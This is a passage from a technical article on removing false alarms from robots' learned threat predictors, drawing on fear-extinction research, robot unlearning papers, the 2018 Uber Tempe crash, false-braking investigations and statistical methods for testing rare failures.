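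ConFER's most useful prediction is that less fear returns after counterconditioning, in which the cue comes with a reward, than after ordinary extinction, in which it comes with nothing. Counterconditioning gives the cue its own lasting link to the reward neurons. In the simulation, this cut the fear that returned after 21 days by more than half. Rajagopal and Polk present this as a prediction for experiments to test.

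### How much of the old memory survives

The accounts disagree most about what ordinary extinction does to the original memory:

| Account | Original memory after standard extinction | What could weaken it further |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla-Wagner with context | Partly weakened | Anything that restores the prediction error, such as a new context |
| Latent causes | Intact if the learner infers a new situation | Safe trials assigned to the old situation |
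| Morén-Balkenius | Intact | Nothing |
| ConFER | Intact | Nothing, although a reward can create a lasting competitor |

The complete recovery of freezing in Quirk's rats seems to favour an intact memory, but freezing is an imperfect measure of memory strength. A rat can't freeze for longer than the tone lasts, so a memory at half strength might produce as much freezing as one at full strength. The faster second extinction is also ambiguous, because it could mean that the threat memory was weaker or that some safety learning had survived.

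Very early extinction might erase the fear memory rather than just suppress it. In *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time*, Myers, Ressler and Davis (2006) found little or no return of fear when extinction began between 10 minutes and an hour after learning, which they interpreted as erasure. Fear returned strongly when extinction began after 24 or 72 hours. Song and colleagues can explain this by recency, since safe trials soon after the shocks are more likely to be assigned to the same situation as the shocks.

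Later experiments complicate that explanation. Charles and colleagues say that researchers now generally consider immediate extinction less durable than extinction a day later. In *Long-term maintenance of immediate or delayed extinction* (2010), Johnson, Escobar and Kimble found less recovery after immediate extinction than after delayed extinction when the test came relatively late, but more when it came sooner. An experiment with only one test date could therefore support either conclusion, depending on the date.

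Researchers have also tried to change the original memory directly. In *Neural computations of threat*, Levy and Schiller describe the idea that a reminder makes a stored memory temporarily unstable, so that new information can alter it before it stabilises again. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* (2020), mice with month-old fear memories explored an open arena for five minutes, two hours before a reminder and extinction. Their fear didn't return in tests of renewal, spontaneous recovery or reinstatement. But in other experiments, a reminder before extinction increased later renewal and reinstatement. Even when fear doesn't return in any of the three tests, freezing alone can't show whether the memory changed or the animal learned safety well enough to suppress it.

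## Removing a learned alarm from a robot

Psychologists mostly weaken an animal's fear indirectly, by changing what the animal experiences. Engineers have direct access to a robot's memory, so they can also write an exception into its software or edit its network. The right change depends on why the alarm seems needless.

The dock robot may brake for forklift drivers' yellow vests because its training recordings showed yellow signs on wet floors and hardly any vests. A vest doesn't make concrete slippery, so this association was always false, and the engineer can remove it everywhere. She should first check whether the alarm also did something useful. If braking for vests has kept the robot away from the people wearing them, the robot needs another rule for that before she removes the alarm.

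If a contractor has laid a high-grip floor at the dock, the alarm there is out of date, but the robot's records of sliding still describe the old floor accurately. The new surface may wear smooth, and other warehouses with the same predictor may still have bare concrete. Similarly, a yellow sign doesn't indicate a hazard in the storeroom where the cleaners keep their signs, but it still does at the dock. In both cases the engineer should silence the alarm only in that place, and on the new floor it should stay silent only until the next grip test.

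A rare hazard is easy to mistake for a false alarm. If the robot collides on a fraction $p$ of its passes, the chance of $n$ passes in a row without a collision is $(1-p)^n$. In the earlier cost example, slowing down was worthwhile when the probability of a collision exceeded about 0.35%. To be 95% confident that the true probability is lower than that, the engineer needs about 860 consecutive passes without a collision, not counting passes on which the alarm made the robot slow down. Fifty passes without a collision would rule out only rates above about 6%.

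### Four ways to silence an alarm

| Intervention | What the robot still stores | What else changes | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on harmless encounters | Old slide recordings, and possibly part of the association | Scores for other cues that depend on the same weights | Restore a saved copy, losing anything learned since |
| Raising the alarm threshold | The whole association | Every weaker alarm goes silent too | Lower the threshold |
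| An override limited to a context | The whole association | Nothing outside the context, but the robot may ignore real dangers inside it | Delete the rule or let it expire |
| Editing model weights | Unknown without testing | Possibly other alarms and skills | Detach the edit, if the engineer kept it separate |

Suppose the predictor scores a yellow sign at 0.9, a vest at 0.8, a wet sheen at 0.7 and a dripping trailer at 0.6, and the alarm threshold is 0.5. Raising the threshold to 0.85 stops the alarm for the vest, but also for the sheen and the trailer. A higher threshold can remove a single false cue without losing any true ones only if the false cue scores lower than all of them.

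The engineer could retrain the predictor by adding recordings of vests on dry concrete, labelled "safe". If the network relies on colour, the easiest way to fit these examples is to lower its score for everything yellow, so she has to keep signs on wet floors in the training data. Even then, the robot may brake for a vest again in a place the new recordings didn't cover, much as an animal's extinguished fear returns in a different context.

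Tesla announced a context-limited override for its cars in 2016. Some harmless objects look dangerous on radar, and Fortune (2016) reported that the company planned a "whitelist" of road signs and bridges that its cars could safely ignore. According to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016), the cars would at first only compare the moments when the radar software would have braked with what the driver did. Once several cars had passed an object safely, Tesla would add it and its location to the list.

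Logging what the software would have done while a person drives is a good way to collect evidence, because the driver carries on regardless and the log includes outcomes that a working alarm would have hidden. A few safe passes may be enough to override an alarm about a bridge, which has the same clearance every day, but not one about a floor that is sometimes wet. The override should apply only to the bridge, not to the whole location, or the car might ignore a lorry stopped underneath it.

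An override with an expiry date seems best for the storeroom and the new floor because it leaves the predictor intact and an inspector can read the rule. The vest alarm should be removed everywhere, so retraining or weight editing is more suitable.

### VLA-Forget and where a behaviour is stored

Unlearning is a deliberate edit that removes one association or behaviour and keeps the rest. *VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, April 2026) applied it to vision-language-action models. The paper's example is a robot that is told to pick up the blue cup but grasps the red one.

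The fault could lie in any of three parts of the model. The vision encoder may represent the cups badly. The projector, which converts the encoder's features into a form the language model can use, may link the word "blue" to the wrong cup. The language model, which produces the actions, may tend to reach for red cups. Correcting only one of these parts could leave a fault in another, such as a visual shortcut or the tendency to reach for red cups.

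VLA-Forget needs examples of the behaviour to remove, examples to keep, and near misses, which resemble the unwanted cases but should stay unchanged. It then picks the layers to edit. In the language model, it ranks each layer $l$ by

$$\text{Sig}(l)=\frac{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l}L_{\text{forget}}\rVert}{\lVert\nabla_{\theta_l}L_{\text{retain}}\rVert+\varepsilon}$$

where $\theta_l$ stands for the layer's weights and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The top of the fraction measures how strongly changes to the layer affect the unwanted behaviour, and the bottom how strongly they affect everything else. A similar score for the vision encoder and projector also favours layers where the two effects don't pull in the same direction.

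The software edits the vision encoder first, then the projector and finally the language model. It trains small add-on weights called adapters and leaves the original weights alone, so an engineer can take the edit out again. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{retain}}+\lambda_{\text{feat}}L_{\text{feat}}-\lambda_f L_{\text{forget}}-\lambda_m L_{\text{mismatch}}$$

$L_{\text{retain}}$ measures errors on examples of the behaviour to keep, and $L_{\text{feat}}$ measures how far the internal features drift on those examples and the near misses. $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the error in reproducing the unwanted actions, and $L_{\text{mismatch}}$ is the difference between the new and old outputs in the unwanted cases. These last two terms have minus signs, so training increases them. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term.

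These are some of the results for OpenVLA on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations:

| Method | Loss of accuracy on unwanted actions | Loss of accuracy on other actions | Task success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.89 | 0.45 | 40% | 5% |
| NPO | 0.83 | 0.23 | 74% | 8% |
| VLA-Forget, vision encoder only | 0.80 | 0.27 | 65% | 12% |
| VLA-Forget, language model only | 0.85 | 0.23 | 74% | 8% |
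| VLA-Forget, projector and language model | 0.86 | 0.22 | 77% | 6% |
| VLA-Forget, all three parts | 0.88 | 0.21 | 78% | 5% |

Gradient ascent trains the model to get the unwanted actions wrong, and it badly damages everything else the model has learned. NPO (negative preference optimization) is gentler, and VLA-Forget performs only modestly better than NPO. VLA-Forget claims in its summary a 9% improvement in retained reasoning and task success over strong baselines, but the increase from 74% to 78% is a relative gain of about 5%.

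The results support editing more than one part of the model, but they don't show much benefit from including the vision encoder. Adding it raised task success by only one percentage point, while rates typically varied by one to three points between repetitions. The edited model was also 21 percentage points less accurate on actions it was supposed to keep. The main comparison omits the original model's task success, so it doesn't show how much practical skill the robot lost.

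Compressing the model partly undid the removal. Engineers often store weights with fewer bits so that a large network fits on a robot's computer. With 4-bit weights, safety violations rose from 5% to 8% for VLA-Forget and from 5% to 16% for gradient ascent. An unwanted behaviour can therefore return without new training, so engineers have to test the version that will run on the robot.

Ranjan and Polyzou don't claim that the method guarantees erasure, and they leave open whether it removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses the behaviour. They also warn that repeated edits could gradually degrade the model and that someone could misuse unlearning to suppress safety constraints. An engineer who removes a genuine alarm by mistake would also suppress a safety constraint.

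### Editing features tied to a recurring mistake

*VLA-Forget* edits selected layers. Lee, Park and colleagues instead target individual features inside the model in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (October 2026). They study "state hallucination", in which a robot acts as if it had achieved something it hasn't. An arm might close its gripper on empty air, move the empty gripper across the table and open it over the plate.

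The team recorded the model's activations and trained a sparse autoencoder on them. This network rewrites each list of activations as a combination of 4,096 features, with at most 100 active at once, which makes it easier to link a feature to a particular behaviour. The software also separated the features by image region, such as the gripper or the target object. It then compared each feature's average peak activity $\bar m$ in three kinds of run:

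$$s=\bar m_{\text{hallucinated failure}}-\tfrac12\big(\bar m_{\text{clean success}}+\bar m_{\text{other failure}}\big)$$

A feature with average peaks of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 would score 0.6. Including the other failures matters because a feature that becomes active in every failed run isn't specific to hallucination. The final selection also penalised features associated with success.

Their method, SOUL, trained adapters to suppress the five combinations of region and feature most associated with hallucination and to strengthen the five most associated with success. The team tested it on pick-and-place tasks in two simulated benchmarks:

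| Test and method | Runs with a hallucination | Task success | Success without hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, original | 70.0% | 26.0% | 16.0% |
| OpenVLA, gradient ascent | 84.0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA, SOUL | 44.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| π0.5, original | 40.0% | 41.9% | 39.0% |
| π0.5, gradient ascent | 60.0% | 4.8% | 3.8% |
| π0.5, SOUL | 22.9% | 54.3% | 52.4% |

Gradient ascent made hallucinations more common. It trained the models away from the recorded bad actions without training them toward better ones. SOUL improved both models considerably, although OpenVLA still hallucinated in 44% of its runs. In 50 runs across both models on a physical Franka arm, success without hallucination rose by an average of 20 percentage points, and failures with hallucination fell by 22 points.

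SOUL preserved 89% of good behaviour, averaged over successful runs and steps without a hallucination. It also turned 40% of failed runs into successes and corrected 78% of hallucinated steps. Some of the gain comes from strengthening good features, since the average rate of success without hallucination was 52.2% with that part of the training and 48.3% without it.

Lee and colleagues write that they know of no previous unlearning baseline for robot policies, although *VLA-Forget* had appeared six months earlier. They compared SOUL only with gradient ascent, an older method, so it is not yet known whether SOUL or VLA-Forget works better.

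### From robot policies to threat predictors

Both papers edit robot policies, and neither tries to remove an alarm from a threat predictor. It is reasonable to infer that their methods could help, since a camera-based predictor also has a vision network whose features feed its output. An engineer could use vests on dry floors as the examples to forget, signs on wet floors as the examples to keep, and vests on wet floors as the near misses.

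Removing a false alarm may also remove a true one if both depend on the same feature. If the vest and the sign both activate a feature for yellow, suppressing that feature would remove the warning about the sign as well. Damage is also harder to notice in a predictor than in a policy. A robot whose edited policy can no longer pick up a cup will fail at its next attempt, but an edited predictor that no longer detects the danger of oil will seem normal until there is oil on the floor. Losing 11% of true warnings could be dangerous, although losing 11% of good behaviour may be acceptable in exchange for a large gain in task success.

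Editing a policy can also unintentionally affect a failure monitor. SOUL deliberately alters the activations that a monitor such as SAFE relies on, so the engineer would have to recalibrate the monitor after such an edit, and possibly retrain it.

### One second in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car under computer control struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A rule in the car's software delayed emergency braking to limit the effects of false alarms. The case shows how suppressing alarms can also suppress the response to a real danger, though it involves neither extinction nor unlearning because engineers wrote the rule.

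The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash. These are the main events from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | The radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 44.6–44.8 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
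| 2.6 | 44.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It changes the classification to "other", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | It predicts a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognises an emergency and starts the delay |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends, and the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
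| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Uber called the delay "action suppression". The software held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The software relied on the operator to respond in an emergency, but didn't alert her when the delay began.

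A rough calculation suggests that removing the delay alone wouldn't have prevented the collision. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Braking immediately at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. But the software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would still have hit at about 35 mph. After the delay, the software also ruled out hard braking if it could only soften a collision.

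The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The software also had trouble predicting the pedestrian's path because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

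Uber's setup also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

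After the crash, Uber shortened the delay while testing the effects and then removed it entirely. It also allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash, so this result doesn't show how the change would have worked at the earlier speed.

### When needless braking causes harm

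Uber's concern about false alarms was legitimate, because needless braking can also cause crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is investigating automatic emergency braking on an estimated 250,000 Daimler trucks from model years 2017 to 2022. Land Line's *NHTSA investigates automatic emergency braking on Daimler trucks* describes the first complaints, which ranged from a brief touch of the brakes to a complete stop in the travel lane.

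NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation in May 2023 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis on October 23, 2025. By then it had reviewed 347 reports, according to its *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025). Of these, 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The agency says the reports may relate to the alleged defect, but it hasn't confirmed that false alarms caused the crashes, injuries or death. Daimler says the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by five miles per hour.

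The case was still open in the spring of 2026. In April, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026) asked Daimler about false-alarm rates, braking thresholds and how a driver can override the brakes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA25006-01* (2026) gave the company until July 13 to answer seven of the 16 questions, including those on thresholds and overrides.

In August 2025, Daimler Truck North America's *Detroit Assurance Kentucky Interstate 71 Road Hazard* (2025) warned owners that their trucks might brake for no reason on a southbound overpass near Louisville. The company advised them to avoid the overpass or be ready to override the brakes in the centre and left lanes. It also asked the state to fix the feature causing the false alarms. Suppressing the alarm at that location could stop the needless braking, but the system would still have to distinguish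 the feature from a broken-down car.

Needless braking doesn't always lead to crashes. NHTSA received reports of unexpected braking in about 25,900 Teslas. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, but NHTSA identified no collisions. It closed the investigation on June 29, 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard and a large fall in complaints in the years after Tesla updated its software (*Unexpected Brake Activation*, 2026). The fall is weak evidence that the updates worked, because complaints had also risen and fallen with publicity. NHTSA adds that closing the case doesn't rule out a defect.

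Drivers in the Tesla case typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Drivers who have to do this often may switch the system off, which would remove its true alarms along with the false ones. NHTSA's summaries of the Tesla and Daimler cases do not include the number of drivers who switched it off.

An engineer can often reduce the harm from false alarms by changing how the robot responds instead of removing the alarm. If the cleaners leave a sign out all day and the floor is only occasionally wet, the dock robot could slow gently to 0.75 metres per second before it reaches the sign. At that speed it can stop within 0.19 metres on a wet floor, the same distance it needs at full speed on dry concrete.

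## Testing a learned threat predictor

Slowing the dock robot near a yellow sign should shorten its slides, but it will also delay some deliveries and won't help where the predictor misses water. An engineer has to measure slides, delays and missed water together, because a change that improves one often makes another worse.

### Five measures to report together

Ordinary operation shows how often the robot stops needlessly, but it includes too few wet floors to show how often the predictor misses one. The engineer therefore also needs staged hazards, such as a foam pallet behind a wet patch. She could run 100 approaches with the alarm disconnected, all set up so that the robot slides into the pallet, and 100 more with the alarm connected. These might be the results:

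| Measure | Source | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed threats | Staged approaches, alarm disconnected | 6 of 100 had no alarm in time |
| Lead time | The same approaches | Median 3 seconds, but under 1.2 seconds in one approach in ten |
| Harm after the robot's response | Staged approaches, alarm connected | 4 of 100 ended in a collision despite a timely alarm |
| False alarms | 200 hours of ordinary work, with a floor check after each alarm | 14, or 0.07 per hour |
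| Tasks lost to caution | Deliveries with the predictor on and off | 9 more late or abandoned per 1,000 |

The predictor's miss rate is 6%, but if that rate is the same in the second set, the robot still hits the pallet in about 10% of approaches. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.07 per hour for each robot causes about 22 needless stops a day in a fleet of 20 robots working 16 hours a day.

The share of time spent under an alarm is a poor substitute for the number of alarms. As mentioned earlier, the OpenVLA monitor that Mahato and Ren tested gave 3.32 warnings per run, but these took up only 2.63% of the steps. If each run lasted 30 seconds, that would be about 400 warnings an hour.

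A response can also cause failures of its own. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, tested a simulated Go2, a four-legged robot, on uneven ground. When a learned risk score was high, a specialist policy took over from the ordinary walking policy. In 119,920 matched pairs of runs, this turned 681 failures into successes, but it also turned 335 successes into failures. A report that gave only the net gain of 346 would hide the new failures. (The test included far more difficult ground than the robot would normally meet, so these counts aren't everyday rates.)

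Overall failure rates can also hide a rare defect. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compared two versions of a surgical robot's controller, one with a known defect that appears only when two motors approach their physical limits. Random testing gave nearly identical overall failure rates for the two versions. The defective version did worse near the motor limits, but an engineer would have had to look at that region separately to see it. At the dock, she should report results separately for wet and dry floors, and for each kind of cue.

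### Splitting the data

A camera that takes ten frames a second on a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second records a frame every 15 centimetres. Neighbouring frames are almost identical and nearly always have the same label. If an engineer pools the frames from 20 runs and randomly assigns 80% to training and 20% to testing, about 96% of the test frames will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A network that has only memorised those runs can therefore score very well on the test and fail on a new run.

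The fix is to assign whole runs to one side or the other. What else she should hold out depends on what she wants to claim:

| Held out | What the test can show | What training and test data still share |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | It works on new runs of a familiar errand | The errand, the dock and the robot |
| Tasks | It works on a new errand | The dock and the robot |
| Places | It works in a new warehouse | The robot's camera and tyres |
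| Robots | It works on another robot | The warehouse, unless she holds that out too |

She also needs separate runs for setting the alarm threshold. Mahato and Ren describe a data split that their own study lacked. It keeps each episode in one partition, uses different starting positions for training and testing, and tests the predictor separately on new random seeds, new tasks and new image changes. They propose computing confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes, because frames from the same run aren't independent observations.

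He and colleagues give a formula that shows how much correlation matters. If $N$ measurements have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between pairs, the variance of their mean is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big[1+(N-1)\bar\rho\big]$$

They use the formula for training data, but it applies to any average. With 300 frames and a correlation of 0.9, the expression in brackets is about 270, so the frames provide little more information than one independent measurement. Similarly, a million frames from three warehouses provide only three examples of a warehouse.

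### What a clean record can prove

Suppose the robot completes 300 staged approaches without a collision. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the standard upper bound on the true risk for independent trials. With $k$ failures in $M$ trials, it is the largest failure probability $e$ for which

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{M}{j}e^j(1-e)^{M-j}\ge\beta$$

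where $\beta$ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The sum is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer failures. With no failures, this reduces to the calculation used earlier for passes without a collision, $(1-e)^M=0.05$:

$$e=1-0.05^{1/M}\approx\frac{3}{M}$$

For 300 trials, this is 0.99%. A single collision in the 300 would raise it to about 1.6%.

The bound applies to each encounter with the hazard. If the robot meets a wet floor ten times a day, a 1% risk would mean a collision about every ten days. Even a robot with a true risk of 0.1% has about a one in four chance of colliding at least once in 300 approaches, and so of failing to show that its risk is below 1%.

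Retesting a robot until it passes invalidates the result. A robot with a true failure risk of 1% per approach has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 approaches without a failure. If the engineer allows five attempts at the test without meaningfully changing the robot, the chance of at least one clean run rises to 22%.

She would need about 300,000 independent exposures without harm to lower the bound to 1 in 100,000. At two minutes each, that is 10,000 hours, or about 125 eight-hour days for ten robots. One collision would raise the requirement to about 474,000 exposures.

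The exposures also have to be independent. Suppose she runs the 300 approaches on ten mornings, 30 on each, with one mopping per morning. If the floor alone decides the outcome, all 30 approaches each morning end the same way, so she has only ten independent trials and the upper bound is 26%. By the formula above, even a correlation of 0.1 between approaches on the same morning cuts the effective number from 300 to about 77 and raises the bound to roughly 3.8%. More approaches on the same mornings would help only a little, so she should spread the approaches over more mornings, floors and robots.

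Brunke and colleagues distinguish three levels of safety, in which a robot is encouraged to respect a constraint, respects it with a stated probability, or always respects it. Harm-free trials can support a claim at the second level, but no number of them can prove that a robot will never cause harm.

Simulation makes it easier to run many trials, but measuring rare failures can still take a long time. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) reports an estimated failure probability of 5.6 in ten million for one simulated system. Estimating it by plain random sampling took two billion samples and 520 days of sampling time. Engineers therefore try to find failures faster, or make them more common in the simulator and then correct the probability estimate to account for the change.

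### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for failures in simulation. One program controls the robot, and another, the tester, controls its surroundings. At the dock, the tester might set where the floor is wet and when a forklift appears. It gains reward for causing a collision and loses reward for choosing unlikely events. Over many runs, it learns to cause collisions through events that could plausibly happen.

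Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, state the aim precisely. Let $x$ be a sequence of disturbances with probability $p(x)$, let $f(x)$ be 1 if it leads to failure and 0 otherwise, and let $\mu$ be the overall probability of failure. Among failures, the probability of $x$ is

$$p_F(x)=\frac{f(x)\,p(x)}{\mu}$$

Adaptive stress testing looks for the $x$ with the highest value. If only three sequences cause a collision, with probabilities of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 50,000 and 1 in a million, the tester should find the first, which accounts for 83% of collisions. It may never report the other two. Some search methods look for a variety of failures instead. *RoboMD*, tested in simulation and on a physical arm, found up to 23% more distinct vulnerabilities than methods based on vision-language models.

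In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) applied adaptive stress testing to an autonomous ship. The tester controlled two other ships, each of which could change course up to five times. They penalised abrupt course changes instead of using measured traffic probabilities, so the collisions the tester found look plausible but aren't necessarily the most likely ones.

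The tester caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic cases. Four more training runs with the same settings gave between 64 and 69 collisions. Training took more than five days on average. All 100 cases came from the tester's own training set, so the result doesn't show how well it would find failures in new traffic. The 68% rate also isn't the ship's collision probability, because the other ships were trying to hit it. In some of the 32 cases without a collision, the other ships were too slow or too far away to cause one.

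Sitorus and colleagues then changed the collision-avoidance system so that the ship turned to port instead of starboard. The same tester now caused only 19 collisions, but after further training on both versions it caused 55. Most of the initial drop occurred because the tester had learned to exploit the old system, not because the new one was safer. An engineer who updates the dock robot should therefore retrain the tester before comparing versions.

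A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a 2026 paper on testing trained agents, reports 19 experiments that ended after 100,000 trials without a failure. If 100,000 independent trials drawn from normal operating conditions produced no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000. But an adaptive tester chooses each trial based on earlier ones, so that calculation doesn't apply to its results.

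### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often failures happen. The engineer makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulator, then gives each run a weight to correct for this. If a condition $s$ has probability $P(s)$ in normal operation and $q(s)$ in the test, the weight is $w(s)=P(s)/q(s)$. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

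Suppose the floor is wet on 1% of real approaches and the engineer makes it wet on half of 1,000 simulated ones. Each wet run has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each dry run 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If 40 wet runs end in a collision and no dry run does, the estimated collision probability is 40 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.08%. Plain sampling would probably have produced at most one collision in 1,000 runs.

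The weights can also make the estimate sensitive to a single collision. One collision on a dry floor would add 1.98/1,000 and raise the estimate from 0.08% to 0.28%. The method works well only if the engineer has guessed correctly where most failures occur. If she left out a real condition altogether, the weights could not account for failures in that condition.

He and colleagues used a learned risk score to choose difficult ground for the simulated Go2. From 119,990 weighted runs, they estimated that the ordinary policy failed 3.58 times in 10,000. The weighted runs produced at least 681 failures, compared with about 43 expected from the same number of plain runs. With the specialist policy added, the estimated failure rate fell to 1.47 in 10,000. Much of this improvement came from lowering the threshold for calling the specialist, which cut the rate from 2.43 to 1.47 in 10,000 without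 further training.

Another test used 50 weighted trials of a physical arm placing a banana on a plate. The estimated failure rate fell from 11.15% to 3.72%, with a 95% interval of 1.31–6.63% for the improved system. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, which accounts for uneven weights, was 12.44, so the 50 trials were roughly equivalent to a dozen equally weighted ones. The interval also excludes uncertainty in the learned risk score.

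Importance sampling may help only a little when failures aren't very rare. Dietrich and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor whose true failure probability was about 1.37%. After a million runs, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain sampling. To keep any single run from dominating the estimate, they drew 85% of the samples from the same distribution that plain sampling uses, which limited every weight to about 1.18.

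### From the simulator to the dock

Both methods can find or count only the failures that the simulator can produce. If the simulated concrete always grips as if it were dry, the tester will never find a slide, and importance sampling will estimate the probability of a slide as zero. Even a simulator with realistic water will give the wrong collision rate if it assumes that the floor is wet on 1% of mornings when the true figure is 5%.

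Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, checked whether failures found in simulation also happen on a physical robot. They searched in simulation for altered object shapes that made a robot arm fail, then tested a real arm on such shapes. Its success rate fell from 90% to as low as 22.5%. Training on the difficult shapes raised it back to as much as 90%.

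This is good evidence that a simulator can find real weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many the simulator misses, which matters more for safety. To look for missed weaknesses, an engineer has to start from physical failures and check whether the simulator reproduces them.

She can also compare predicted and actual collision rates. If the simulator predicts a collision in 8% of wet approaches, she can stage 50 of them at the dock with foam pallets. About four collisions would be consistent with the prediction. Fifteen would mean the simulator badly underestimates collisions on wet floors, and she shouldn't trust its estimates of rarer events either. A good match would support the simulator's predictions only for the conditions she staged.

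### Testing after an alarm has been removed

A removed alarm needs a separate test, because a single check where the engineer removed it may miss its return elsewhere. The test proposed here adapts procedures researchers use to detect renewal, spontaneous recovery and reinstatement in animals. It is an extrapolation from extinction research, not an established robot test.

Take the two alarms from the warehouse. The engineer removed the alarm for yellow vests everywhere, by retraining the predictor on vests recorded in one aisle. She silenced the alarm for yellow signs only in the storeroom. The correct results differ:

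| Test | Yellow vest on a dry floor | Yellow sign |
|---|---|---|
| Original context (the dock) | No alarm | Alarm |
| Removal context (the aisle or the storeroom) | No alarm | No alarm |
| New context (another warehouse) | No alarm | Alarm |
| All three places again after 30 days | No alarm | As before, unless the override has expired |
| All three places again after a simulated slide with neither cue in view | No alarm | As before |

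If the vest alarm returns at the dock but not in the aisle, the retraining probably covered too few places, and the engineer needs recordings from more of them. If the sign no longer sets off an alarm at the dock, the override is also suppressing an alarm that it should leave in place.

A network with fixed weights doesn't change with time alone, so for a robot that uses one, the 30-day test checks the effects of new lighting, worn parts and software updates. A robot that keeps training may also have relearned the association from old recordings of slides. In the test after a new incident, the engineer should let the robot learn from the simulated slide as it usually would, including any retraining of its predictors that the company normally does after an accident.

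The first encounter in each place should be scored separately, because renewal had disappeared by the fourth tone in the rats that Charles and colleagues tested. A robot that learns during the test may change in the same way. Unlike an animal researcher, an engineer can save a copy of the predictor and start every test from it.

After a predictor has been trained to stop treating vests as threats, the tester should also check that it still warns about real hazards, including a wet floor with a sign, a wet floor without one, and a person in a vest standing on a wet floor. A predictor that ignores vests everywhere but no longer warns about water fails the test. In each place, 59 independent encounters without a vest alarm would show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of the alarm returning is below 5% per encounter. Correct warnings in 59 independent encounters with real hazards would put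 the same limit on missed threats.

### What standards and law ask for

ISO revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The standard calls for manufacturers and integrators to assess risks and make safety functions, such as protective stops, sufficiently reliable. These requirements are easier to apply to a speed limiter than to a neural network. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a paper on testing robot policies before deployment, says that ISO 10218 and its companion ISO/TS 15066 offer limited guidance on validating learned policies. A manufacturer can avoid part of the problem by keeping the predictor as an extra layer on top of fixed distance and force limits, as suggested earlier for the dock robot.

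Two standards written mainly for vehicles come closer to covering a missed wet floor. ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise when a sensor or algorithm isn't good enough for the situation, even though nothing has broken. Road vehicle developers who follow it look for the conditions that trigger such hazards and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for developers of autonomous products to produce a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. It sets no pass mark for performance, so the developer still has to justify figures such as 1 collision in 100,000 exposures.

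A robot that has to balance, such as a humanoid, may fall on someone if an emergency stop cuts its power, so a test of its alarm has to include the fall or controlled crouch that follows. In 2025, an ISO group was working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright.

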